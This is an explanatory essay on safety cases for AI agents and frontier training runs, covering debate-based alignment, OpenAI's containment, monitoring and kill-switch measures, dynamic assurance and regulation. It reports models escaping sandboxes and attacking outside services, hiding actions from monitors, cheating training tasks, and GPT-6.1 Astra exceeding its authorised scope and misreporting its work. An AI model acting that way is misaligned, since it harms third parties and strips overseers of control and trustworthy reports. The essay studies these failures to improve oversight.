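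To answer the criticism fully, a developer would need a reason to expect good behaviour from the way it trained the model. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and colleagues (2025) attempt this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the first detailed sketch to use theory about training, rather than test results, as its central evidence. In the proposed training, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and people judge parts of the argument. The rules should make honesty the best strategy for both sides, so that a system trained to win also becomes mostly honest.

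The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought both systems close to their best strategies.
2. Systems that play this way give wrong or dishonest answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that fraction from growing past a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. The second fails if a system can win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues have ideas about both problems, but don't think anyone could make a strong argument from their sketch yet.

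The fourth claim does depend on the setting. The developer multiplies the worst loss from one decision by the number of decisions the system makes before its next round of training. If one bad decision wastes at most £200 of computing time and the developer retrains after every 500 decisions, it can lose at most £100,000 between rounds. An AI company might accept that. In the pharmacy, the worst single decision could kill someone, so even one error before the next round of training would be too many.

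Buhl, Pfau and colleagues therefore apply their argument only to an AI research assistant inside the company that built it. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a written report and is then reset. They also exclude questions that depend on value judgements. Their sketch comes closest to describing what the York group wants, a system that its developer built to be safe, but it covers a smaller range of uses than any of the other arguments.

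## Can restricting an agent supply the missing boundary?

The debate sketch covers one research assistant inside one company. Developers and deployers can likewise restrict a real agent's use until the safety argument covers it, as Aurora did when it kept its trucks to one road in good weather. They might limit the agent to a single task, a short list of tools or an isolated group of computers. Software can enforce some of these limits as firmly as the locked door in Building 7, but others work only as long as the agent follows them.

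### A system that scores bids

Lee and colleagues, the CSIRO group, tried out their safety case template on an AI system that evaluates tenders (companies' bids for public contracts) for a government. They want each claim to state its own conditions, meaning the setting, the controls around the system and any assumptions about the model's abilities. For a system of this kind, with invented details, part of the safety case might look like this:

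- Claim: for one department's contracts under £1 million, with version 3 of the system and an official making every award, unfair awards are no more common than before.
  - Sub-claim: the system scores bids about as consistently as an official does.
    - Argument: no bid has an agreed correct score, so the analysts compare the system's disagreements with the officials' own.
    - Evidence: 400 old bids, each scored by two officials and then by the system.
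  - Sub-claim: a bidder can't raise its score by writing instructions to the system.
    - Argument: the tests cover the kinds of instruction that bidders are likely to try.
    - Evidence: scores for old bids with and without such instructions.
  - Sub-claim: a bad score rarely decides a contract.
    - Argument: the system can recommend a winner but can't award anything, and the official checks its reasons.
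    - Evidence: the system's list of permissions, and records of how often officials overrule it.

Suppose the two officials differ by more than ten points on 60 of the 400 bids, and the system differs from an official by that much on 56. The system looks about as consistent as another official. But if both officials tend to favour companies they have heard of, the system could get this result by copying that preference. The department could test for that by swapping the companies' names and scoring the bids again.

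The method works the same way here, even though the most likely harm is that a company loses a contract it deserved, which a nuclear inspector might not call a safety issue. The narrow job also removes much of the testing problem, because the department has years of old bids whose mix roughly matches what it will receive next year. That gives it an operational profile, which no developer of a general-purpose agent has.

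The archive's one serious gap is that all its bids were written for human readers. Once companies learn that a machine gives the first score, some will start writing for the machine, and the department has no past examples of that. Restricting what the system does won't let the department control how bidders respond to it.

### A training run as an installation

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply the same strategy to something much larger, a training run. A training run has a known location and owner, and the company chooses the tasks.

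OpenAI did not always expect a separate safety argument for training. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with High capability, and only a model with Critical capability also needed them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covered models deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. In August 2026, the company decided that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might have Critical hacking capability, which meant that the training environment itself could be a source of severe harm.

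The tender system and the training run can both be compared with the six things that a nuclear operator settles first:

| | Tender system | Frontier training run |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a model, if the supplier keeps it available | A model that changes throughout the run |
| Place | One department | Computers that the developer controls |
| Use | Scoring bids | Tasks that the developer selected |
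| Hazards | A fairly short list | Partly unknown, because new abilities appear during training |
| Limits | It recommends and never awards | No live internet access, few privileges, rules for stopping |
| Responsible party | The department, which depends on its supplier | The developer |

A training run has a clear location and a clearly responsible developer, but it lacks a stable object to assess because training is meant to change the model. A safety argument written on the first day will no longer describe the model by the end of the run. The developer can save copies along the way and test each one, but the tests always lag behind the training.

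OpenAI similarly gives "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason for doubting that it can match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A developer who trains a model for another month can't calculate which new skills it will have.

### What goes into OpenAI's version

The guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents. The Indian Express describes the technical safeguards in some detail, and they fall under three headings:

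- Alignment training should make the model less inclined to misbehave. Agents and people look for training tasks in which a model could score well by cheating, and fix them. Developers also track whether the model recognises tests, with limits that block the run if it does so too often.
- Containment should keep any misbehaviour inside the sandbox. Testers use partly trained copies of the model to attack the sandbox, the computers that host it and every service it can reach. The company stores the agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them afterwards.
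- Monitoring should catch whatever gets through. An urgent alert goes to a person on call, and the system can pause the run automatically.

One recommendation is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, even though it might reveal cheating. If a grader lowered the score whenever a model wrote "I could cheat here", training might teach the model to stop writing this down while continuing to cheat. The monitors would then lose one of their best sources of information.

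卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the fullest account of the operating practices. After a team writes its safety case, someone else writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of training is directly responsible for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the argument if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw.

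The dissent partly addresses Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. It also makes an "apologetic" safety case harder to write. However, the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants the model. A nuclear operator has internal reviewers too, but it also needs permission from ONR.

After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause in the model's training. They might remove one part of the training and see whether the behaviour disappears, or run the model repeatedly from the same point and count how often it repeats the behaviour. OpenAI says it should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings at the end.

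Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks a developer who did all this would be "miles ahead" of current practice but still wouldn't have an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on lists of risks. He also wants an attempt to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. This matches good practice in older industries, where engineers learn a lot from near misses. A company that logged only successful escapes would have very little data until it had a disaster.

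By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. This makes the safety case somewhat like a permit, but the requirement doesn't show how good the approved arguments are.

### Two boundaries that failed

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face while attempting a task. An argument that an agent's mistakes can't hurt anyone outside because it is in a sandbox can therefore no longer take containment for granted. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It restructured its research systems, extended its monitoring and decided that, for now, the responsible way to train frontier models was without live internet access.

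Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also set itself time limits in August. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff then couldn't rule out a likely security violation within another 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity.

On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access despite the restrictions. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, both well within the limits. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, people were unsure whether to stop it, and it continued for about two and a half hours until someone ended it manually.

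Like the factory's rule about the pressure alarm, a rule for stopping a run needs evidence that people obey it. OpenAI had such a rule, but its incident was evidence that the rule didn't yet work under pressure, which had little to do with emergent complexity. Staff at any hazardous plant can rehearse a shutdown, and it is reasonable to expect a safety case to include records of the rehearsals. OpenAI's explanation for falling short of nuclear standards therefore accounts for only part of the gap.

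OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. One flaw was in a data compression tool widely used in web software. The boundary around a training run therefore depends partly on other people's software, which the developer also has to account for.

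In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An agent that acts every five seconds can take 1,800 actions in two and a half hours but only seven in 35 seconds, so this is a large improvement to one step of the response. But a person or program still has to give the order, and the same agent could take 180 actions in the 15 minutes before the monitor's alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* also points out that the system doesn't prevent a model from attempting something risky.

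### Do the layers fail together?

OpenAI describes its protections as defence in depth. The September incident partly supports that description, since the monitor detected the isolation failure, but it may not detect every one. Suppose isolation fails in one run out of 100, and the monitor misses one in 50 of those failures. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to how the isolation failed, a model escapes undetected once in 5,000 runs. But a model skilled enough to find a gap in the isolation may also be better than average at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the escapes by such models, the rate rises to one in 200, which is 25 times higher.

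The model's own ability would then act like the bad batch of bearings in the reactor's pumps. This is plausible. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

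Having the strongest available models attack the boundary is a sensible way to test it. If they fail, the developer can argue that models up to this level of skill are unable to get out, which is called an inability argument. The argument stops applying once training produces a more skilled model, as it is meant to. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits several layers of isolation can't guarantee that a more capable model won't get through.

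High-pressure steam will leak through any crack in a reactor's containment, but it won't try another route when the first is closed, as an agent might. Engineers can also calculate the highest pressure the steam will reach and build the containment to withstand that pressure plus a margin. Nobody has a comparable calculation for a future model's attempts to get around its restrictions.

### Staying within its authority

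At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had reached the internet. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that, compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done and had more trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would carry on with a task without asking permission, and sometimes use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

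A reactor has no equivalent of this fault. Its operator has to enforce limits on temperature and power, but a reactor can't be given permission to do one thing and decide to do another. If a user tells an agent to tidy her calendar without emailing anyone outside the firm, and its email tool can reach anyone, only the agent's obedience keeps the message inside. The scope of the tank's safety case was a description of a room. Part of the scope of an agent's safety case is a prediction about how the agent will behave, so it needs an argument and evidence of its own:

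- Claim: the agent stays within what its user has authorised, or does no serious harm if it strays.
  - Sub-claim: software blocks the most dangerous actions, whatever the agent attempts.
  - Sub-claim: before any other action that might exceed its authority, the agent asks.
  - Sub-claim: if it fails to ask, someone finds out in time to put things right.

GPT-6.1 Astra's scope violations undermine the second sub-claim of this argument, and its dishonesty undermines the third, because users often learn what an agent did from the agent's own summary. A deployer could replace the summary with an independent log, but someone would have to read it.

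Long jobs make the second sub-claim harder to support. If an agent oversteps its authority in one decision out of 1,000, the chance of at least one overstep is about 5% in a job with 50 decisions and about 63% in a job with 1,000. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly says that a model's persistence on long tasks gives it more opportunities for unwanted actions. A few OpenAI employees using such a model ran into new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

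That episode and the cancelled release are both reasons to favour restriction, because in each case OpenAI found the problem while relatively few people had the model. Both events also show why a developer shouldn't rely heavily on the first set of tests.

### From the sandbox to the customer's computer

OpenAI's November account of its safeguards describes how the protections change as more people get access. It names four layers: alignment, security and sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring with a response. The mixture depends on the stage:

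| Stage | What the model can reach | What the safety argument mostly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, plus OpenAI's messages, code and internal systems | Alignment, controls on the system, live monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect, including their own computers | Alignment and controls on the system, with monitoring in most settings |

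The middle row draws on IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which lists the main worries at that stage as models bypassing restrictions and sending sensitive information to unauthorised places. A safety review must approve each move to the next stage.

It makes sense to start with the strictest limits, when the developer knows least about the model. But as the model becomes more useful, the safety argument relies less on restrictions and more on the model's disposition, which is the hardest part to support. Good behaviour at the research stage provides little evidence for it, because a model that has never had live internet access hasn't shown that it can be trusted with it.

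Outsiders have begun to examine the behavioural claims. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work should complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the plan for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people inside the company for four months. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developer's intentions:

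1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, the monitors would be able to detect it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors would miss most attempts. Apollo will publish its conclusions and their limits, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. The assessors also cannot stop a run, which ONR's inspectors would consider a large omission.

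### The price of a smaller job

A restriction barely reduces an agent's usefulness if it removes something the job never needed. The tender system, for example, can score bids without an email account. Other restrictions reduce or eliminate the benefit of having the system. Suppose the department receives 2,000 bids a year and an official takes three hours to score each one, for a total of 6,000 hours. If officials instead spend an hour checking each of the system's scores, the department saves 4,000 hours. If they have to read every bid in full, it saves no time. A shorter check saves more time but weakens the sub-claim that a bad score rarely decides a contract.

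Asking for permission involves a similar trade-off. An agent that asks before every step is tedious to use, and people who get 50 requests a day will probably start approving them without reading. Never asking, however, contributed to the failure of GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers have to train for something in between, and the right balance depends on the task, so one that suits work on a programmer's test files would be wrong for managing a pharmacy's insulin.

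OpenAI's tighter research environments required a lot of engineering and caused significant costs and delays. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the models it covered. In December, the company said that the September pause had also made it lose some ground to competitors, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI proposed common standards requiring every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability, so that careful developers wouldn't lose out.

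These costs fall mainly on the developer, but a weak boundary can harm people who never agreed to take part. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that training should go ahead only if a developer can guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses, and that any difficulty in doing so is the developer's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if it were limited and the developer paid for it, but not if it could be catastrophic.

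Heelan's guarantee is stricter than anything ONR requires of a reactor, which may operate with a small remaining risk to its neighbours. But the reactor's operator must estimate that risk and justify it to a regulator before starting up. The outsiders put at risk by the training runs of summer 2026 found out only afterwards.

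## Who keeps the argument valid when the agent changes?

A customer can also learn too late that an agent has changed. Suppose a hospital books outpatient appointments with an agent that runs on a model rented from a developer. The agent reads letters from family doctors, puts each patient on the urgent or the routine list, and sends out a date. The hospital's managers approve a safety case for the agent in March. One night in June, the developer replaces the model with a newer one. Nobody at the hospital has changed anything, and the agent still reads letters and sends out dates the next morning.

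A nuclear operator would have had to approve such a modification first, and Lee and colleagues point out that aircraft software stays frozen after certification. The hospital's evidence is about the old model, though the new one may well be safer.

### What can change, and who can see it?

The model is only one of the things that could change after March:

| What changes | Example | Who changes it | Who can see it |
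|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A newer version sorts letters differently | The developer | The developer, and the hospital if it gets a notice |
| Instructions | "Fill cancelled slots first" | A hospital manager, or the developer for instructions it adds to every request | Whoever wrote them |
| Tools | The booking system's "priority" field gets a new name | The software supplier | The supplier, and IT staff who read its notes |
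| Documents | Family doctors adopt a new referral form | The doctors | The hospital's clerks, after a while |
| Users | Ward staff start booking scans with the agent | The staff | Anyone who reads the logs |
| Other agents | Patients' own AI assistants start asking for earlier dates | Patients, and the makers of the assistants | Possibly nobody |

The hospital could discover most of these changes if it looked, but no single person or company sees all of them.

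*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes a real example from the legal department of a large aerospace company. Staff with no engineering training had built an agent that had begun to handle sensitive work. When somebody asked how they would find out if it stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, no one could answer. Levy and Berger worry most about failures that produce no error message. For example, an agent that has lost access to half its documents can keep writing answers from the other half.

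Levy and Berger propose a "readiness contract", a short list of conditions that software checks on a schedule and after every known change. In their example, the conditions are that the agent can reach its documents, sample questions bring up current material, the tools return the expected fields, the output has all its parts, and a named person is responsible for the agent. The hospital's agent could pass all five checks on the morning after the update and still misjudge which patients are urgent. To catch that, the hospital would also need to run sample letters through the agent and compare the results with the right answers, a test that Levy and Berger include in their longer list of checks.

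The safety case can also specify which changes invalidate it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots and similar systems, recommends identifying the model version, tasks, tools and lines of authority in the top claim, and listing the changes that require new evidence. If the hospital's managers had approved a claim about "version 3", the June update would have invalidated it that night, but they would still have needed a way to find out that version 3 had been replaced.

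### Claims with measurements attached

A dynamic safety case links its claims to live measurements, each with a limit set in advance. When a measurement crosses its limit, someone has to review the claim.

In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) apply the idea to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. They build each indicator from a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of operation the metric covers. For the claim that aircraft run off the side of the runway at most once in a million taxi operations, the metric would be the number of such events, the threshold would be one, and the exposure would be a million operations.

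A small fleet might take years to reach a million operations, so Denney and Pai also attach indicators to the barriers that should prevent the accident. One indicator counts how often the camera system fails to disengage when it should. Engineers could see that number rise long before an aircraft left the runway.

These indicators also help with what safety researchers call practical drift. An airport might let aircraft stray slightly further from the centre line in good weather to clear the runway faster. No accident follows, so the looser limit becomes normal, and then someone loosens another. The same could happen at the hospital if the nurse who double-checks the agent's letters gets busy and checks fewer each month.

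Cârlan and colleagues applied dynamic safety cases to frontier AI. In Lee and colleagues' description of the proposal, the developer ties claims to live metrics through "Checkable Safety Arguments", and a management system partly automates revision of the safety case. For instance, if a test score crosses its limit, software could mark every claim that relies on it as unsupported. People would still have to decide whether to restrict the model, collect more evidence or withdraw the claim.

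### One claim through the June update

The hospital's claim in March might look like this:

- Claim: with version 3 of the model, the agent puts no more than 1 in 500 urgent patients on the routine list.
  - Evidence: the agent sorted 6,000 old urgent letters and misplaced three, which supports a limit of about 1 in 770 at 95% confidence.
  - Indicator: a nurse rereads two letters in every five, chosen at random. If she finds more than two misplaced patients among the latest 1,000 urgent letters she has reread, the managers review the claim.

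If the agent keeps misplacing 1 urgent patient in 2,000, as it did in the test, each set of 1,000 letters has about a 1.4% chance of causing a false alarm.

Version 4 treats "please see her soon" as routine and misplaces 1 urgent patient in 100. The hospital receives 50 urgent letters a day, and the nurse rereads about 20 of them. On average she finds her third error after rereading 300 letters, which takes 15 working days. By then 750 urgent letters have arrived and the agent has misplaced seven or eight patients. The nurse has caught three, so four or five are still waiting on the wrong list.

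The managers must now return to version 3, if the developer still offers it, or have staff sort the letters by hand. Someone must also reread every letter since the update. The managers then need to look for other claims that relied on tests of version 3, such as the claim that the agent copies dates correctly, because those claims have lost their evidence too.

The indicator worked, but a warning from the developer would have worked better. With two weeks' notice and early access, the hospital could have run version 4 on the same 6,000 letters. It would have found about 60 errors instead of three, before any patient was affected. The version number is therefore the most useful measurement in this dynamic safety case, and only the developer can guarantee that the hospital sees it in time.

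Lee and colleagues offer a template for such updates. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Developers support the claim by showing that they followed a change procedure, that the new version is not worse than the old one by a statistically significant margin, and that the live indicators are within their limits.

The comparison between versions could miss a large change if it uses too few cases. In Lee and colleagues' tender pilot, an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers for 200 synthetic bids. The reviewers' inconsistency was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it. If those are percentages of bids, each is about six of the 200. If an update doubled that number to 11 or 12, the increase could easily be mistaken for chance.

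Small declines can also accumulate. If each update raises an agent's error rate by 20% and still passes a comparison with the previous version, the error rate after ten updates is about six times the original. The hospital can avoid this by comparing every version with the limit it set in March.

### Has anybody run one?

No developer appears to have published results from running a full dynamic safety case on a deployed general-purpose model. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate their system on a template for cyber risk. Denney and Pai illustrate theirs with invented numbers and describe an early version of the software. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reviews about a decade of related research on autonomous systems, including monitors that detect when a design assumption is no longer true and software that then modifies the argument. The autonomous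 systems in that research usually have a narrower job than a general-purpose agent.

Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor for office agents and tested it on six scenarios, such as a missing document or an agent with no owner. It gave the expected answer each time, and it reported "unknown" when it couldn't check whether a source was current. But they wrote the scenarios and the expected answers themselves, and the auditor doesn't run continuously. It is also a customised chatbot built on someone else's model, so if the hospital used one to watch its booking agent, a single update could alter both at once.

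Companies would also need to connect incidents to the claims in their safety cases. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research finding that even leading firms with formal safety frameworks often have no system for linking incidents to their safety documents. Without that link, an engineer could fix a fault and never learn that it had disproved a claim.

### The developer's half and the hospital's half

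Many proposals divide the safety argument between the developer and the deployer. The developer covers the model and states conditions for its use, as a railway supplier does, and the deployer covers the setting. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call these two parts upstream and downstream safety, and ask what the developer would have to give the deployer to connect them.

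Their answer is a list of general ways models go wrong, which the deployer then makes specific. One is distributional shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training. A self-driving car company would ask whether the differences between French and German roads could send its car on an unsafe path. Then it would ask whether the signs are the same, mean the same and are the same size, since a smaller sign is harder to see from a distance. The hospital could do this with its letters. The developer knows that unfamiliar abbreviations confuse the model, and the hospital's clerks know which abbreviations the local doctors use.

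McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars that could be fitted to each wheel, to the back axle, or to the back axle and both front wheels. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one real car. They also note that developers report attacks on their models succeeding tens of percent of the time, while a downstream engineer may need a failure rate of one in a million. Whether this gap matters depends on how the model is used, which the developers' figures don't cover.

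In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) invented a company called RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team then tried to use Google DeepMind's published argument, that Gemini 2.5 couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, as one component of RobotCorp's own safety case.

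The team doubted that the argument was relevant to RobotCorp and found serious objections that the company could not resolve. They narrowed the plan from general use to one department's coding agent and added controls on how the company checks and releases code, but they still could not justify deployment. They then reduced the decision to whether to pay for more controls and evidence.

Barrett had already led the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case, so the team began with many criticisms of it. RobotCorp is also fictional, and nobody collected real evidence about its controls. Still, a customer could hardly have had a better chance, because the developer had published a detailed argument. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers don't currently supply safety cases for customers to use as components.

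RobotCorp might argue that it could switch the agent off if the agent misbehaved. The team raised three difficulties about timing: the delay between noticing and responding, the chance that the agent becomes more capable while the claim is supposed to hold, and code that is already inside robots the company has sold. The developer can't recall those robots, even if it withdraws the model. Similarly, going back to version 3 doesn't help the patients whom version 4 put on the wrong list.

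Faults that many customers share can also go unnoticed. If version 4 misreads "soon" at 40 hospitals, each might find two or three errors and blame its own doctors' handwriting. The developer could see the pattern only if the hospitals reported their errors, and it has no duty under their safety cases to collect those reports. A contract could fix much of this by requiring notice of updates, access to old versions for some months and a shared list of faults. A large hospital group might be able to negotiate such terms, but a pharmacy probably couldn't.

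### Seven weeks at the top

Someone other than the author also has to check the argument, and a model can be overtaken before that check is finished. The research organisation Epoch AI has found that the top model on its capability index stays there for a median of about seven weeks. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming argument took three months, long enough at that rate for the top model to change nearly twice. The assessment of the UK HPR1000 reactor took five years, long enough for about 37 changes.

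The comparison is somewhat unfair because the hospital doesn't have to switch models whenever a new one outperforms the others, and a reactor design has far more parts than an argument about scheming. But a developer that releases a model every few months can't wait years for each verdict.

Long documents make this worse. According to the Hazards Forum, safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations are now 400 to 800 pages long, and inspectors have reached different conclusions about the same installation. If a reviewer rejects the revised safety case for version 4, the hospital may not be able to tell whether the model got worse or the reviewer was stricter.

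Reviewing only what has changed works quite well when the supplier renames a field in the booking system, because few claims depend on that field. But a new model affects nearly every claim about the agent's behaviour, so the reviewer has to redo almost the whole review.

AI could help review assurance cases. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes an attempt to turn the review rules into prompts for a language model. Reviewing is still mostly manual, and the researchers want to keep a person involved. But agents may change too fast for people to maintain the arguments by hand, according to *Accountable partial understanding*, so automated upkeep may be hard to avoid.

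If software writes the revisions and more software reviews them, the hospital could have a valid, up-to-date safety case that nobody there understands. Barrett and colleagues would have the person who decides whether to approve the agent show that she understands the safety case. She would explain the argument, defend it without AI help and find the flaw in a plausible but wrong version. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether her decision depends on it. A hospital manager can approve the agent without knowing how a neural network works, but she needs to know who sorts the letters when the agent is off. The team has designed tests like these but hasn't yet checked whether they work.

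### What does the law require?

European rules come closest to requiring developers to keep this sort of argument current. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the safety chapter, developers send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. Much like a safety case with an expiry condition, the report must justify why the model's large-scale risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

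A developer must update the report before releasing any deliberate change that seriously undermines the justification, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. ONR approves a reactor in advance, but the code doesn't require the AI Office to do the same for each model. The code also concerns risks on the scale of a major cyberattack, so a developer could comply fully without telling the hospital about version 4.

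In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and AI laboratories plan to set up a standards body in 2027. How useful these are to a deployer will depend on whether the audits and standards cover what a developer must tell its customers.

Oversight is split between regulators, just as the safety case is split into separate arguments. A maritime authority would oversee an AI that plans ships' voyages, but McDermid and colleagues doubt that such bodies have the legal powers or the staff to deal with the general-purpose model that the AI is built on.

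### Does writing a safety case harm people's judgement?

All this work might make things worse. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt shares Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. He expects the pressure to be worse at an AI company, because it would want to look good and very likely wouldn't stop if its researchers failed to make the case.

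He would rather have companies publish risk reports that compile the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' opinions and risks that nobody can rule out. Companies wouldn't have to conclude how large the risk is. Outsiders with no financial ties to the company would review each report and check what the company had removed before publication.

Greenblatt also gives a good argument against his own proposal. Evidence about AI risk will probably be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. Sparse evidence is a reason to stop if companies have to prove safety, but under a risk report it may look like a reason to carry on. He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but expects them to respond with bad safety cases and doubts pointing out the flaws would lead to strong action. He would allow a safety case inside the risk report,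 where reviewers could criticise it.

Feakins and colleagues reply that he has noticed the same fault in recent AI safety cases as they have, but wrongly blames the safety case method for it. They argue that a proper safety case would already collect the evidence of risk he wants.

But a company that would release the model anyway can ignore a safety case, however good it is. Updates probably strengthen Greenblatt's point. By the tenth revision of the hospital's safety case, whoever revises it starts from a document that already concludes the agent is safe, and the hospital relies on the agent every day.

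Limits set in advance give some protection. The hospital's managers chose "more than two in 1,000" in March, before they knew anything about version 4, so in June they can't easily decide that three is fine. They could still raise the limit, but they would have to do it openly if the safety case recorded who changed it and why.

However, an indicator only covers what somebody thought to measure, which gives Greenblatt's risk report an advantage. Suppose a clerk mentions that elderly patients keep getting appointments at 7 a.m. If no claim in the safety case is about appointment times, her remark has no obvious place in the argument, but it would fit easily in a report of what staff said had been worrying them.
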